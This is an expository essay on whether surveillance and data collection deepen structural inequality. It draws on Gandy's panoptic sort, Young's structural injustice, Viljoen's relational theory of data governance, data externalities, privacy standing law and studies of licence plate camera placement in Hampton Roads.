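# Surveillance and structural inequality: does data collection entrench existing differences in power?

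## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many scholars of surveillance argue that large-scale data collection deepens existing inequality. Firms and government agencies record what people buy, where they go, what they earn and whom they know, and use the records to decide who gets a loan or a discount and whom the police visit. On this view, data collection reduces people's privacy and also gives the organisations that hold the records knowledge that the people in them lack. These scholars also argue that because the records come from an unequal society, decisions based on them tend to reproduce that inequality.

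Amazon, for example, uses a data-driven system to choose where it offers free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount in *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2022), found many US cities where the share of white residents whose neighbourhood qualified was more than double the share of Black residents. Amazon answered that it had designed the system around cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true, but where Black and white residents live in different districts, a rule about cost can sort people by race without anyone intending it. Barocas and colleagues remark that there would have been no similar outcry if the system had favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit. The racial pattern matters because it follows a long-standing disadvantage.

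### Surveillance, data extraction and knowledge asymmetry

Surveillance here includes more than spying. In *Surveillance*, the sociologist David Lyon (2022) defines it as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people. A hospital that tracks an infection and a shop that tracks its customers both fit this definition. Lyon describes four stages, each building on the one before: watching bodies, sorting people into categories, digitizing the records, and collecting data continuously and automatically, which is known as dataveillance. Sorting is much older than the computer. During seventeenth-century plagues, authorities gathered details about victims so that they could treat groups differently.

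Radiya-Dixit and Djanegara (2023), in *Race and Surveillance Brief*, define surveillance as the systematic observation of communities in order to control them. This definition usefully draws attention to groups, but it also makes control part of what surveillance means. Whether a given programme controls people or helps them should be decided by evidence. Lyon's definition leaves that question open, so it is better for testing the claim.

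Data extraction means collecting information about people's lives and turning it into a resource that the collector controls. A shop does this when it builds a purchase history for every customer, but not when the shopkeeper simply keeps an eye on the door. In *Seeing like a market*, the sociologists Fourcade and Healy argue that modern organisations follow a "data imperative" to collect as much as they can, and that the scores and rankings a person receives as a result work as a kind of capital. *Social injustice in surveillance capitalism* goes further and treats separating people from their own data as an economic injustice in itself, one that makes further injustices possible once companies sort the data into categories.

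Knowledge asymmetry exists when one party knows much about another, who knows little about the first party or how it uses that knowledge. This asymmetry is central to Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from data about everyday behaviour. Lyon gives an older example in *Surveillance as Social Sorting* (2003). Around 2001, a seller offered an American physician a list of all her perimenopausal patients who were not on oestrogen replacement therapy. Someone outside the consulting room could identify these women by their treatment, and presumably few of them had heard of the seller.

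### Structural injustice

The word "structural" comes from political theory. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Iris Marion Young (2003) explains it through the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. Sandy has to move because a developer has bought her run-down city building to convert it into condominiums. Flats near the mall cost too much, and the ones she can afford are a long bus ride from work, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job, then learns that she must deposit three months' rent. She no longer has the money and now faces homelessness.

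Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and one letting agent even goes out of his way to help. She has broken no rule. A housing market of this kind predictably leaves some people in her position, so Young does not count it as bad luck. She calls it structural injustice, meaning harm that results from social processes in which many people take part. Usually no one can trace a particular part of that harm to a particular person's act.

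Young insists that structures exist only in what people do. Sandy looks to the suburbs partly because others think they are safer and more comfortable. As those people move there, the suburbs gain better schools and shops while the city districts they leave lose resources, which makes the belief truer than it was. Past decisions also leave behind roads and railway lines that limit later choices. A database of past decisions can plausibly limit them in much the same way.

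Estlund (2020) asks how a social structure can be wrong, and not merely bad, if there are no culprits, which he calls the culprit problem. Maeve McKeown, who also works in Young's tradition, has added a category of "deliberate" structural injustice, but Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that the idea of intention behind it remains under-analysed. The dispute bears on data because a company that builds a scoring system is far easier to identify than the many buyers, lenders and planners behind Sandy's trouble. Calling the effects of its system structural may understate the company's responsibility. Still, researchers can measure whether a system widens a gap without first deciding whom to blame.

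### From the panoptic sort to structural surveillance

Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made an early and full version of the argument in *The Panoptic Sort* (1993). The title alludes to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard could inspect any cell at any time. Gandy focused on what the watcher does with the information. Zimmer (2006), in *Panoptic sorting…with a twist of lime*, quotes Gandy's definition, which covers the collection, processing and sharing of information that people generate as citizens, employees and consumers, and its use to control their access to goods and services. Crawford (2022), in *Lessons From The Panoptic Sort*, describes the sort's three operations: identification, classification and assessment. An organisation establishes who someone is, puts the person in a class, and estimates what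 people in that class are worth to it.

Gandy held that classifying people always includes assessing them, and that poor people, above all poor people of colour, came out of the process as "damaged goods". Virgilio (2022), in *A Turn to Gandy From Inside The Panoptic Sort*, explains his reasoning. Statistical findings about past behaviour may not last, so they are an unfair standard for important judgements, and people find it hard to leave the categories that result. In 1993 Gandy thought the system was beyond reform because it could serve no purpose except control. He sounded less absolute nearly thirty years later in *Oscar Gandy Interview*, where he spoke to the privacy scholar Solove. He welcomed new privacy laws in Europe and California, said that the uses of data worried him more than its collection, and hoped that reducing inequality might come to count as a justification for using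 data. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier position, because if data can serve to reduce inequality, the effect of a particular system has to be investigated.

Lyon extended the argument from individuals to populations, using the term "social sorting". His 2003 chapter describes a Canadian marketing firm, Compusearch, that grouped the country's neighbourhoods into clusters, from "Urban Elite" to "Big City Stress". Marketers who matched such clusters to postcodes could give valuable customers special offers and good after-sales service, and everyone else less information and worse treatment. Lyon denies that this amounts to a conspiracy and calls surveillance "always ambiguous".

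*The History, Means, and Effects of Structural Surveillance* (Vagle, 2016) uses the term "structural surveillance" to connect surveillance with structural inequality. Vagle, a legal scholar, starts from the peace researcher Johan Galtung, who in 1969 described violence as whatever widens the gap between what people could be and what they are, and called it structural when no particular person inflicts it. Structural surveillance likewise has no obvious watcher. It reinforces itself because law or habit has fixed it in place, and it is ubiquitous in the sense that people who aren't watched endorse or ignore it, while people who are watched come to accept it as part of life. The technology matters little, since regular police patrols were a controversial novelty in nineteenth-century cities, and people now hardly notice either patrols or street cameras. Vagle's most telling example is the general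 warrant, which gave English officials sweeping powers of search. Seventeenth-century Members of Parliament protested when the Crown used it against gentlemen and dissenting Protestants, but thought it proper for vagrants and Catholics. The paper illustrates its hypothesis about who bears the burden of surveillance with historical examples but does not test it, and Vagle leaves measuring the effects to later research.

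Later writers focus on race and poverty. Jefferson's *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US* (2022) reviews this work, including Simone Browne's history of racial surveillance since the slave ships, Cathy O'Neil's and Julia Angwin's criticism of prediction in criminal justice, and Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems. Radiya-Dixit and Djanegara ask "Surveillance of whom?" and object that Zuboff assumes a universal middle-class consumer. They argue that most people may encounter commercial tracking as targeted advertising, but US immigration officers buy data from private companies to find and deport undocumented immigrants. The historical studies establish that record-keeping served domination long before computers, but separate evidence is needed to show whether a particular modern database does so.

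### Models, labels, proxies and false positives

Much of that evidence concerns predictive models, which are rules that use recorded facts about a person to estimate something unknown. A computer usually derives these rules from past cases. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance that they will fail to repay.

To derive the rule, the builder needs past cases with a recorded outcome, called the label. Choosing the label takes judgement because institutions often have no direct record of what they care about. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but its files show only whom the police arrested. Barocas and colleagues point out that a model trained on arrests reproduces the distortions of discriminatory policing. A court can, however, record exactly who fails to appear for trial.

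A proxy is a recorded feature that stands in for something else, as arrest stands in for crime in this example. Proxies can also stand in for membership of a group. Home address, job history and schooling all correlate with race in the United States, as Jefferson notes, so a model that never receives anyone's race may still score races differently.

A false positive is a person the model flags for an outcome that does not happen. Suppose a court uses a model to score 1,000 defendants, 200 of whom would be arrested again if released. The model flags 250 people, including 150 of those 200. The other 100 people it flags are false positives, one in eight of the 800 who would not have been arrested again. The model also misses 50 people, who are false negatives. The errors harm the false positives if a flag leads to jail, and the false negatives if it leads to extra help. A model can therefore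 have the same overall accuracy for two groups but harm one much more than the other, because the mix of false positives and false negatives can differ between them.

### The five links

The claim that data collection entrenches inequality breaks into five links:

1. Collection is unequal. Exposure, meaning how often a system records a person or group, differs between groups.
2. Knowledge is one-sided. The collector learns from the records, and the people in them do not.
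3. Predictions carry past inequality, because labels and proxies absorb earlier treatment.
4. Decisions fall harder on people who are already disadvantaged, through refusals, higher prices, investigations or a larger share of the errors.
5. Results return as data. The system's decisions shape the records on which its next decisions rest, which makes a feedback loop.

Each of these may not hold in a given case. A survey may cover everyone alike, an agency may let people see their own records, a label may measure the outcome well, and a high risk score may lead to help from a social worker instead of a penalty. Even the feedback loop can break if the outcome is recorded regardless of what the system decided.

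Harm also does not require all five links. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' smartphones to detect potholes and report them to the city. Smartphone ownership was higher in wealthier districts, so the data covered poor and elderly areas less fully. Unequal collection, in this case too little recording, was enough to put those areas at risk of slower repairs. The claim that the gap keeps widening by itself depends on the fifth link as well. Barocas and colleagues illustrate that link with public estimates of house prices, where a low estimate may deter buyers and so bring about the low price.

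### Three strengths of the claim, and the baseline

Writers also differ in how much they claim. The weakest version of the claim is that data collection reveals inequality. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women in each occupation, and the imbalances would exist even if nobody counted them. A stronger version is that data collection reproduces inequality, meaning that decisions based on the data carry an existing gap forward unchanged. The strongest version is that data collection amplifies the gap.

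Suppose a lender approves 70 per cent of applicants from one group and 50 per cent from another. If it publishes these figures and lends as before, the data have revealed a gap of 20 percentage points. If it hands decisions to a model and the gap stays the same, the model has reproduced it. If the gap grows to 30 points, the model has amplified it, and if the gap shrinks to 10, the model has reduced it.

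The literature often does not separate the claim that data collection reproduces inequality from the claim that it widens inequality, though the second needs more evidence. Gandy wrote in 1993 that the panoptic sort "reproduces failure". In a later line, which the web page *social sorting* takes from a 2013 book by Zygmunt Bauman and Lyon, he says that statistical discrimination (judging a person by the average of their group because individual information is missing or noisy) "widens the gaps" between those at the top and nearly everyone else.

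All of this depends on the baseline, meaning the alternative to which the gap is compared. Suppose the lender's human staff had approved 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. A model with a 20-point gap would still be unequal, but less so than the staff it replaced. A 2002 study cited by Barocas and colleagues found that automated underwriting of loans was both more accurate and less racially disparate than human underwriting. Replacing human judgment with a model can also widen a gap. Younger defendants are statistically more likely to reoffend, but judges are reluctant to lengthen a sentence for that reason, because they regard the young as less to blame. A model built only for accuracy would drop that leniency.

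The past is not always the right baseline either. If a gap was closing on its own, a model that holds it steady does harm that a before-and-after comparison will miss. The categories used to measure a gap can also change. In 2017 the *New York Times* compared the racial make-up of more than 100 American universities and colleges between 1980 and 2015, but the "multiracial" category was introduced only in 2008, so some of the apparent change may reflect students choosing a different category.

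A court worried about missed hearings can use an algorithm or a judge's hunch to predict who will stay away, and detain them. It could also provide transport and child care so that more defendants turn up, an option left out when we only compare models with officials.

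## How a structural harm differs from a harm to one person's privacy

Privacy law mostly looks at one person at a time and asks whether someone has misused information about that person. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen connects this focus with two classic definitions of privacy. In 1967, Alan Westin defined privacy as a claim to control when, how and to what extent others receive information about you. Ruth Gavison thought of it as limited access, so that a person has more privacy the less others know about them, watch them or come near them. If a woman publishes her diary, she has exercised her privacy under Westin's definition but given some of it up under Gavison's. Under both, the information is about her and any wrong is done to her.

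American law puts the idea of control into practice through notice and consent. A company publishes terms that state what it collects, the user clicks to accept them, and the law presumes the terms are valid. Some statutes add rights over particular kinds of data. For instance, people can dispute errors in their credit reports, and Californians can tell a company to stop selling their information. Each person is responsible for using these rights.

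Consent is a poor way for people to control even their own data. McDonald and Cranor, whom Viljoen cites, estimated in 2008 that an average user would need 76 days to read all the privacy policies they came across in a year. Users can't bargain over the terms, and designers can make refusal tedious. People also can't knowingly agree to a use that nobody has thought of yet. Those who tagged their friends in online photographs in 2009 could not have known that companies would use such pictures ten years later to build facial recognition for the police. Better design might fix some of these problems, but Viljoen's main argument concerns cases where consent has none of them.

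### What counts as harm to a person

Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort privacy injuries into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, relationship and discrimination harms. These range from murder by stalkers who learned their victims' home addresses, as the Open University's *Privacy Harms* recounts, to broken expectations about what a company will do with data. Citron and Solove count broken expectations as a harm to autonomy, along with manipulation and the "chilling effects" that make people hold back because someone may be watching. On discrimination, they write that misuse of personal data can be "particularly costly to women, sexual minorities, and nonwhites", as quoted in a review in the law journal Jotwell. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) objects that such typologies grew out of American case and tort law, and that people experience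 privacy harms very differently.

Citron and Solove wrote their list for judges, who often dismiss privacy cases because they see no harm. A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that is "concrete and particularized" and has happened or is about to happen. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and activists who feared that the National Security Agency was intercepting their calls lacked standing. Some had paid to travel to talk to clients in person, but they could not prove that the agency was listening. Citron and Solove point out that the government knew whether it was listening and had made the answer a state secret.

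The leading case is now *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had checked consumers against a Treasury Department list of national security threats using only their names, and had wrongly marked thousands as potential terrorists. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people. SCOTUSblog reports that TransUnion had sent the credit reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court held that these people had suffered a concrete harm and could sue. The other 6,332 could not sue because TransUnion had not sent the false label in their files to anyone in the period at issue. The vote was five to four. Justice Thomas wrote in dissent that such misconduct had "long merited legal redress". According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, Justice Kagan objected that the court had for the first time barred a specific class of plaintiffs whom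 Congress had allowed to sue.

In federal court, the standing requirement makes it hard to sue over a harm that consists in one group's position relative to another, because the harm is spread over many people, most of whom can show only a slightly higher risk. State courts generally don't require standing, but most claims there still include harm as an element.

### Adam, Ben and a tattoo

Viljoen's central example is based on a real project. In July 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology were evaluating software that recognises tattoos. The FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to thousands of pictures of tattoos on prisoners and arrestees. It wanted software that could identify a person by a tattoo and tell whether the tattoo was the mark of a gang. Viljoen imagines a company, TattooView AI, that sells such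 a tool to the police.

In the first version of a hypothetical case, officers photograph a man called Adam while he is in detention. TattooView AI uses the picture, and the police later detain a man called Ben because he has the same tattoo. The fault is easy to identify under ordinary privacy thinking, because Adam had no choice. A legal right to refuse would protect both men, because Adam would probably use it and the police could not then use his picture against Ben.

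Viljoen then changes the story so that TattooView AI gets its pictures by buying TattooID, a social site where enthusiasts show off their tattoos. Adam, who has left a gang and regrets joining it, posts a photograph of his tattoo there, labels it as a gang tattoo, and hopes it will help identify other members. The company trains its model on pictures like his, the model then treats the tattoo as a sign of gang membership, and the police detain Ben. No one has coerced or deceived Adam, and the police are using his picture as he wished, so this version involves no wrong to his privacy, but Ben, who shared nothing, is in the same trouble as before.

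The police still have to see Ben's tattoo, but it would mean little to them without what the company has learned from Adam and others.

Viljoen distinguishes two kinds of relation in this case. A vertical data relation connects a person with whoever collects their data, as Adam's acceptance of the site's terms connects him with the company. A horizontal data relation connects people who share a feature that the data picks out, as the tattoo connects Adam with Ben. Horizontal relations hold between whole populations. Viljoen uses P_collect for the people whose data the company gathers (Adam and everyone else who uploads a tattoo) and P_use for the people on whom it uses the result (Ben and everyone else with a matching tattoo). The two groups need not overlap. Ben has an interest in what the data implies about him, regardless of whose photograph trained the model.

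In practice, data collected from one person can reveal information about others. Viljoen notes in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* that a customer who sends saliva to a genetic testing company also reveals something about parents, siblings and cousins. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected data directly from about 270,000 Facebook users who had downloaded an app, and through their social networks obtained the profiles of about 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who had consented.

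### Why stronger rights for Adam do not protect Ben

Reformers have proposed two ways to strengthen Adam's position. One is to make data his property, so that TattooView AI would have to pay him. That would give him another reason to upload the picture, and Ben would get nothing. The other is to treat data as an extension of the person, as European law does, and give Adam rights that he cannot sign away. He could then object if the police used his picture to detain him. These rights would cover data collected from Adam, but they would not stop the police from using it to detain someone else. Viljoen calls it "arbitrary and nonsensical" to protect one man but not the other when both have the same interest in not being detained over a tattoo.

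Suppose Adam changes his mind and deletes the picture. The model needs many examples of the tattoo, so losing one makes little difference. Ben would be safe only if nearly everyone with that tattoo withheld their pictures, and neither man can make that happen by exercising his own rights.

Viljoen concludes that the usual accounts of what is wrong with data extraction are incomplete. Some critics say that companies take something valuable without paying for it, and others say that they violate people's autonomy, their ability to form and act on a will of their own. She accepts that both can happen, but she considers data production wrong when it "materializes unjust social relations", either between people and the collector or among the people whom the data groups together. By that test, the tattoo model would be wrong if it helped some people dominate others because of a group they had been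 assigned to. In her example, the label "gang member" follows lines of race, class and language, and Adam's consent doesn't change that.

The same test explains why some data is sensitive. Viljoen contrasts data on who is in the first three months of pregnancy with data on which redheads like cats. Both describe a group, but only pregnancy has historically been used against people. Her wording covers data that "enact or amplify" inequality, so a system can fail the test by maintaining an existing inequality without widening it.

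This is hard to apply because somebody has to judge which relations are unjust, and Viljoen simply stipulates the answer in the tattoo example. Adam thinks that Ben's detention is a good outcome, and residents of a district that suffers from gang violence might agree. To decide the case, we would need to know how often the model is wrong, what happens to the people it flags, and whether the residents end up safer. In a favourable 2021 review in Jotwell, Ari Waldman retells the story with a misidentification. The error makes the injustice plainer, but Viljoen's argument is meant to work without it, because Ben has an interest in how the data is used even if the model reads his tattoo correctly.

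### The economists' version

Economists call the effect on Ben a data externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. In *Too Much Data*, Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar model a market in which a platform buys data from users whose traits are correlated. Each sale also reveals something about the other users, who will then accept a lower price for their own data. As a result, people can end up sharing more than is good for them as a group.

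A small example shows how this works. Suppose that Dora and Eve are neighbours, and that what people like them spend on medicine is correlated at 0.9. Before a company has data on either woman, its uncertainty about Eve's spending is the full variance, which we can set at 1. Then Dora shares her figure. When one quantity predicts another along a straight line, the share of the variance it explains is the square of the correlation, here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so only 19 per cent of the variance in Eve's spending is still unknown. If she refuses to share, 19 per cent is all that she protects. (The typical size of the company's error is the square root of the variance, so it falls less steeply, to about 44 per cent of what it was.)

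Now suppose Eve would want $100 to become fully predictable, and a proportionate sum for any part of that. Dora doesn't mind being known and sells her record for $1. That sale alone takes away $81 worth of Eve's privacy, for which she gets nothing. Eve will now sell her own record for anything above $19, and she accepts $20. If the two records are worth $60 to the company, which paid $21 for them, it gains $39. Dora gains $1, but Eve loses $80, so the three of them together are $40 worse off, although both sales were voluntary. Eve's price was low because Dora's sale had already given away most of her privacy, but anyone who watched her sell for $20 might conclude that she cares little about it.

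How much other people's records reveal about Eve depends on the size of the correlation. At 0.5, Dora's record would leave 75 per cent of the variance unexplained. Records from ten neighbours, each correlated at 0.5 with Eve and with one another, would leave about 55 per cent, and adding more such neighbours would never bring it below half. Refusing data collection therefore still gives some protection for traits that vary a lot between similar people.

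Viljoen agrees that data has externalities but thinks the word can mislead. A factory owner would gladly get rid of the factory's smoke, but a data company would never give up the ability to infer things about Eve from Dora's data, because that ability is much of what it pays for. Viljoen also thinks the word obscures differences between the people affected. Imagine that Alice installs an Amazon Ring doorbell camera and joins its app for sharing crime alerts, which works with the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, are not parties to her contract with Amazon. The camera may make both somewhat safer and may record both, but Cara runs a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence by the police or a neighbour. An economist could record this as a larger harm to Cara. Viljoen considers it a different kind of wrong, because the camera now helps maintain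 racial hierarchy.

The economists' argument explains why individual refusal fails, but showing that this failure deepens inequality requires separate evidence that the harm falls mostly on people who are already worse off. The example of Dora and Eve doesn't assume that Eve is poorer or weaker than Dora, and an externality can just as well fall on the rich.

### Would a fuller list of individual harms be enough?

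A defender of the individual view can reply that the law has counted harms too narrowly. Ben has lost his liberty and perhaps his reputation, and if race played a part, he has suffered discrimination. All of these harms fit on Citron and Solove's list. They also recognise that small harms to millions of people can add up to serious harm to groups and to society, and they argue that in many privacy cases courts should not require proof of harm.

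This reply covers much of what happens to Ben once the police have stopped him. It covers less of what happens to other people with his tattoo, whose risk has gone up a little and who may never learn why. Under the reasoning in TransUnion, a man the model has marked as a gang member in a file nobody has opened yet is in much the same position as the 6,332 class members who lacked standing.

Viljoen accepts that individuals have interests in data about themselves. She gives the example of Amy, who is newly pregnant and wants to keep it private. An employer might learn of the pregnancy from Amy's fertility app, or might hire a firm that compares her with women known to be pregnant and estimates a 95 per cent chance that she is too. The intrusion on Amy is the same, but control over her own app protects her only from the first. Protecting her from the second would take a rule about pregnancy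 data in general. Such a rule may frustrate women who are happy to share the same information with an app in return for its services, so someone has to weigh the two interests.

Still, individual and collective protection are less opposed than the tattoo example suggests. A law that forbade the police to infer gang membership from tattoos would protect Ben wherever the pictures came from, and a legislature could write it as a right that belongs to Ben. Some existing rules come close. The US credit reporting statute limits who may use a report and for what purpose, whatever the consumer has agreed to, and European law requires a lawful basis for any processing of personal data. Viljoen acknowledges both, mostly in her notes. Her argument still holds in one respect, which is that protection has to apply where the data is used on Ben, because even strict rules about how a company collects it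 from Adam don't govern that use.

One could also resist her conclusion by saying that Ben's complaint is a good one but isn't about privacy. Calo, in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, wants a "limiting principle" that shows when some other value, such as autonomy or equality, is more directly at stake. Under that principle, Ben's case might belong to discrimination law or the law of policing. Viljoen answers that data law should treat inequality produced by data as a concern in its own right. She also argues, on practical grounds, that companies gather so much data from Adam because it lets them act on people like Ben, so a law based only on Adam's side of the bargain will rest on a mistaken view of why companies collect the data.

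### Autonomy or equality

Other scholars argued long before Viljoen that privacy has social value. Priscilla Regan holds that it protects the free speech and association that democracy depends on, and that market forces make it hard for any one person to have privacy unless everyone is guaranteed a minimum. Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and says each social setting has its own norms about what is appropriate. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Julie Cohen argues that people form themselves in society and need privacy to shelter them from systems meant to make them "fixed, transparent, and predictable".

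Viljoen replies that these accounts still rest on autonomy. They hold that society suffers when people cannot form and express a will of their own, because democracy needs citizens who can. She agrees, but regards inequality as a further wrong that would remain even if everyone had that ability.

The reply fits Cohen and Regan better than Nissenbaum. Tattoo enthusiasts who show one another their designs presumably don't expect the pictures to end up in a police tool, so the flow breaks the norms of that setting even though Adam welcomes it. Nissenbaum's theory therefore gives grounds for objecting to the second version of the story without claiming that anyone has overridden Adam's will. However, Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that researchers have found the theory hard to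 apply to aggregated data and to facts that an algorithm has inferred.

European Union law requires airlines to hand over passenger records, which the authorities screen for signs of terrorism and other serious crime. Because such criminals are rare, even a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year. Wernick and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland how many innocent people it would be acceptable to flag for the sake of safety. The acceptable rate was 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel. The rate for air travel is 147 times the 0.1 per cent error rate that would produce those 500,000 false alarms.

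Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities, which may explain some of this. But Wernick and colleagues also doubt whether people take account of privacy harms to others. If people don't, norms based on what most of them accept will give little protection to a minority that bears most of the errors. They did not test whether the errors fall on a minority. If false alarms were spread evenly over all passengers, the system as a whole would still cause a harm that individual consent could not prevent, but that harm would not make passengers less equal.

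### When other people's data helps

Horizontal relations also do a great deal of good. A relative's genetic test can lead to early detection of a disease, and medical research depends on learning about one patient from others. Viljoen argues that if data extraction were wrong simply because it makes people legible without their consent, a public health agency would be as guilty as an advertiser.

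Viljoen imagines a town facing drought. Its public water authority, Waterorg, records in detail how each household uses water so that it can share supplies fairly when they run low. The poorest districts are also the driest and have the most to lose. One resident, Cate, objects because the records reveal her daily habits and will probably lead to limits on her use. A right to opt out would not help her, because Waterorg can estimate her use from similar households and apply the same limits. But if many people opted out, the plan might become less accurate, and the poorest districts would suffer most. Viljoen concludes that compulsory collection can be legitimate here if residents have a real say in its purposes and conditions. A private company that collected the same records for profit would not meet that requirement, even if every household had consented.

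The example supports compulsion less than it first appears to. If similar households reveal nearly everything about Cate, Waterorg loses almost nothing by letting her refuse. Compulsion is needed only if many people refuse, or if those who refuse differ from those who don't, so that the records no longer represent the town. How many people can refuse before a scheme stops working is a factual question, and the answers can be disputed. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers at Oxford suggested that contact-tracing apps would work best if about 60 per cent of the population used them. Viljoen cites this figure as a reason not to rely on volunteers, but also notes the counterargument that the apps were effective at much lower levels of use.

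## Who is watched more, and who is missing from the data

Real systems rarely keep the same kind of record on everyone, as Viljoen's imaginary water authority does for every household. Police put cameras on some roads and not on others, and people who fear official records stay away from the places that keep them. The claim that data collection deepens inequality starts from this uneven exposure. Researchers can seldom measure it, because the organisations that run the equipment usually keep its location secret.

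### Licence plate cameras in Hampton Roads

Two drivers sued the city of Norfolk, Virginia, over its automated licence plate readers, roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and store its plate, make and colour in a database that police can search. In November 2025 a federal court in the case unsealed the locations of 614 of these cameras in Hampton Roads, the region around Norfolk. Flock Safety supplies the cameras, and public bodies operate them. The Virginian-Pilot's *Flock cameras identified* (2025) lists 216 in Norfolk and 87 in Newport News, but only 22 in Virginia Beach, which is larger than either.

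In *Surveillance Inequality*, Keener, Finn and Baird (2026) mapped Flock cameras in Hampton Roads by census tract, the small districts the US census uses to describe neighbourhoods. They grouped the tracts by race and poverty and compared each group's share of the cameras with its share of the population. Finn, a geographer, gave the main results in WHRO's *Flock cameras in Hampton Roads surveil Black communities more intensely*. Tracts where at least half the residents are Black have four times as many cameras as majority-white tracts, and high-poverty areas have more than twice as many as low-poverty areas. Relative to population, tracts that are 70 per cent Black have almost eight times the camera share of tracts that are 70 per cent white.

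The gap looks smaller within Norfolk. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the two drivers, quotes the study's finding that 72 per cent of the city's majority-Black tracts have at least one camera, against 51.5 per cent of its majority-white tracts. Those percentages match 18 of 25 tracts and 17 of 33, so a change in three tracts on each side would close the gap. This measure is cruder than a camera count because it treats a tract with one camera the same as a tract with ten. Still, it suggests that part of the regional gap comes from differences between cities. Norfolk has a larger share of Black residents than Virginia Beach and nearly ten times as many cameras.

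The brief also cites the study's finding that more than 60 per cent of the cameras in greater Norfolk are in or next to redlined areas, which lenders once marked as bad risks, largely because Black people lived there.

A camera in a tract records everyone who drives past, including commuters from elsewhere, so these counts are only a rough guide to how often residents are recorded. There is a more direct figure for one of the two drivers. In *Norfolk State's campus is encircled by license plate readers*, Ussin (2026) reports the complaint's claim that cameras logged this person's location 849 times in just under five months, or between five and six times a day. The trial court still ruled for the city because the drivers had not shown that the system tracked people comprehensively, and the drivers appealed.

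### Do the cameras follow crime?

Steve Drew, the police chief of Newport News, told WHRO that cameras are expensive and that his department puts them where violence and calls for service are highest. Norfolk State University, a historically Black institution, has seventeen cameras around its campus, far more than nearby Old Dominion University. Norfolk State's police chief told Ussin that the department would ask for just as many if the university were where Old Dominion is.

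The Hampton Roads study shows that exposure is unequal, but not why. Keener and colleagues describe their method as mapping and descriptive statistics on race and poverty, and their abstract mentions no adjustment for crime. Comparing tracts with similar crime but different racial make-up would help, although the value of the comparison would depend on how crime was measured. Arrests partly reflect where officers already patrol, so calls for service, which residents make, are a better measure.

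Whether the inequality is unjust depends partly on why the cameras were placed where they are and what residents get in return, though the reason for the placement doesn't change how often a driver is recorded. Drew says that people who live near violence tend to support the cameras, and credits the department's technology, including the cameras, with a recent fall in homicides. Homicides might have fallen anyway, so testing that claim requires a comparison with similar places that have no cameras.

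In *Surveillance camera prevalence and racial diversity in ten US cities*, Dahir, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used software to find cameras in Google Street View images of ten densely populated cities and had people check the results. Neighbourhoods with more Black residents had fewer cameras than comparable neighbourhoods with the same crime rate. Cameras were most common in racially mixed areas, and their numbers grew where white residents moved into mostly non-white districts. The researchers suspect that the newcomers use cameras to control their neighbours, but they didn't observe who installed them.

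The two results are compatible if where cameras are placed depends on who owns them. Dahir and colleagues counted any mounted camera visible from the street, including those of shops and private owners, whereas the Hampton Roads list covers only cameras run by public bodies. CNS journalists also found that police-owned cameras in Washington and Baltimore disproportionately watch majority non-white areas. So the evidence that Black neighbourhoods are watched more is much stronger for police cameras than for cameras in general.

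The effects of the extra recording are harder to establish. WKMS's *In Louisville, half the people charged last year in license plate reader* (2026) reports that half of the people charged in plate-reader cases in 2025 were Black, in a city where roughly a quarter of residents are. To know whether the cameras widened that gap, one would need the share among people charged without them. *Discrimination on Wheels* describes a use of the records outside policing, in which companies build risk scores from plate-reader data and market them to car lenders and insurers. By one volunteer group's count, 95 towns have rejected or cancelled Flock contracts, though WVTF's *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (2026) puts the number of communities using the cameras at more than 6,000.

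### When help or a job comes with monitoring

Public housing tenants are less able to avoid cameras than drivers, who can sometimes take another road. Norfolk's housing authority runs 24 of the unsealed cameras. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law cite a *Washington Post* investigation in Steubenville, Ohio, which found that government cameras were about 25 times as likely to observe the daily lives of public housing residents as those of other people in the city. The public housing residents were also nearly three times as likely to be Black.

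In *The Poverty of Privacy Rights* (2017), the legal scholar Khiara Bridges describes how pregnant women who rely on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, face questions about their diet, relationships and past that women with private insurance can largely avoid. A clinic may ask these questions to help, for instance to find out whether a patient's partner is violent, but that doesn't explain why they should depend on who pays, since richer women have violent partners too. Bridges argues that American law treats poverty as a sign of bad character. On this account, poor mothers in practice have no privacy right at all, rather than one that the state keeps violating.

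Mary Madden, Michele Gilman, Karen Levy and Alice Marwick made a related argument about commercial data in 2017. Poor Americans are more likely to depend on a phone for internet access, which exposes them to additional tracking by companies when they already have to answer questions from the state.

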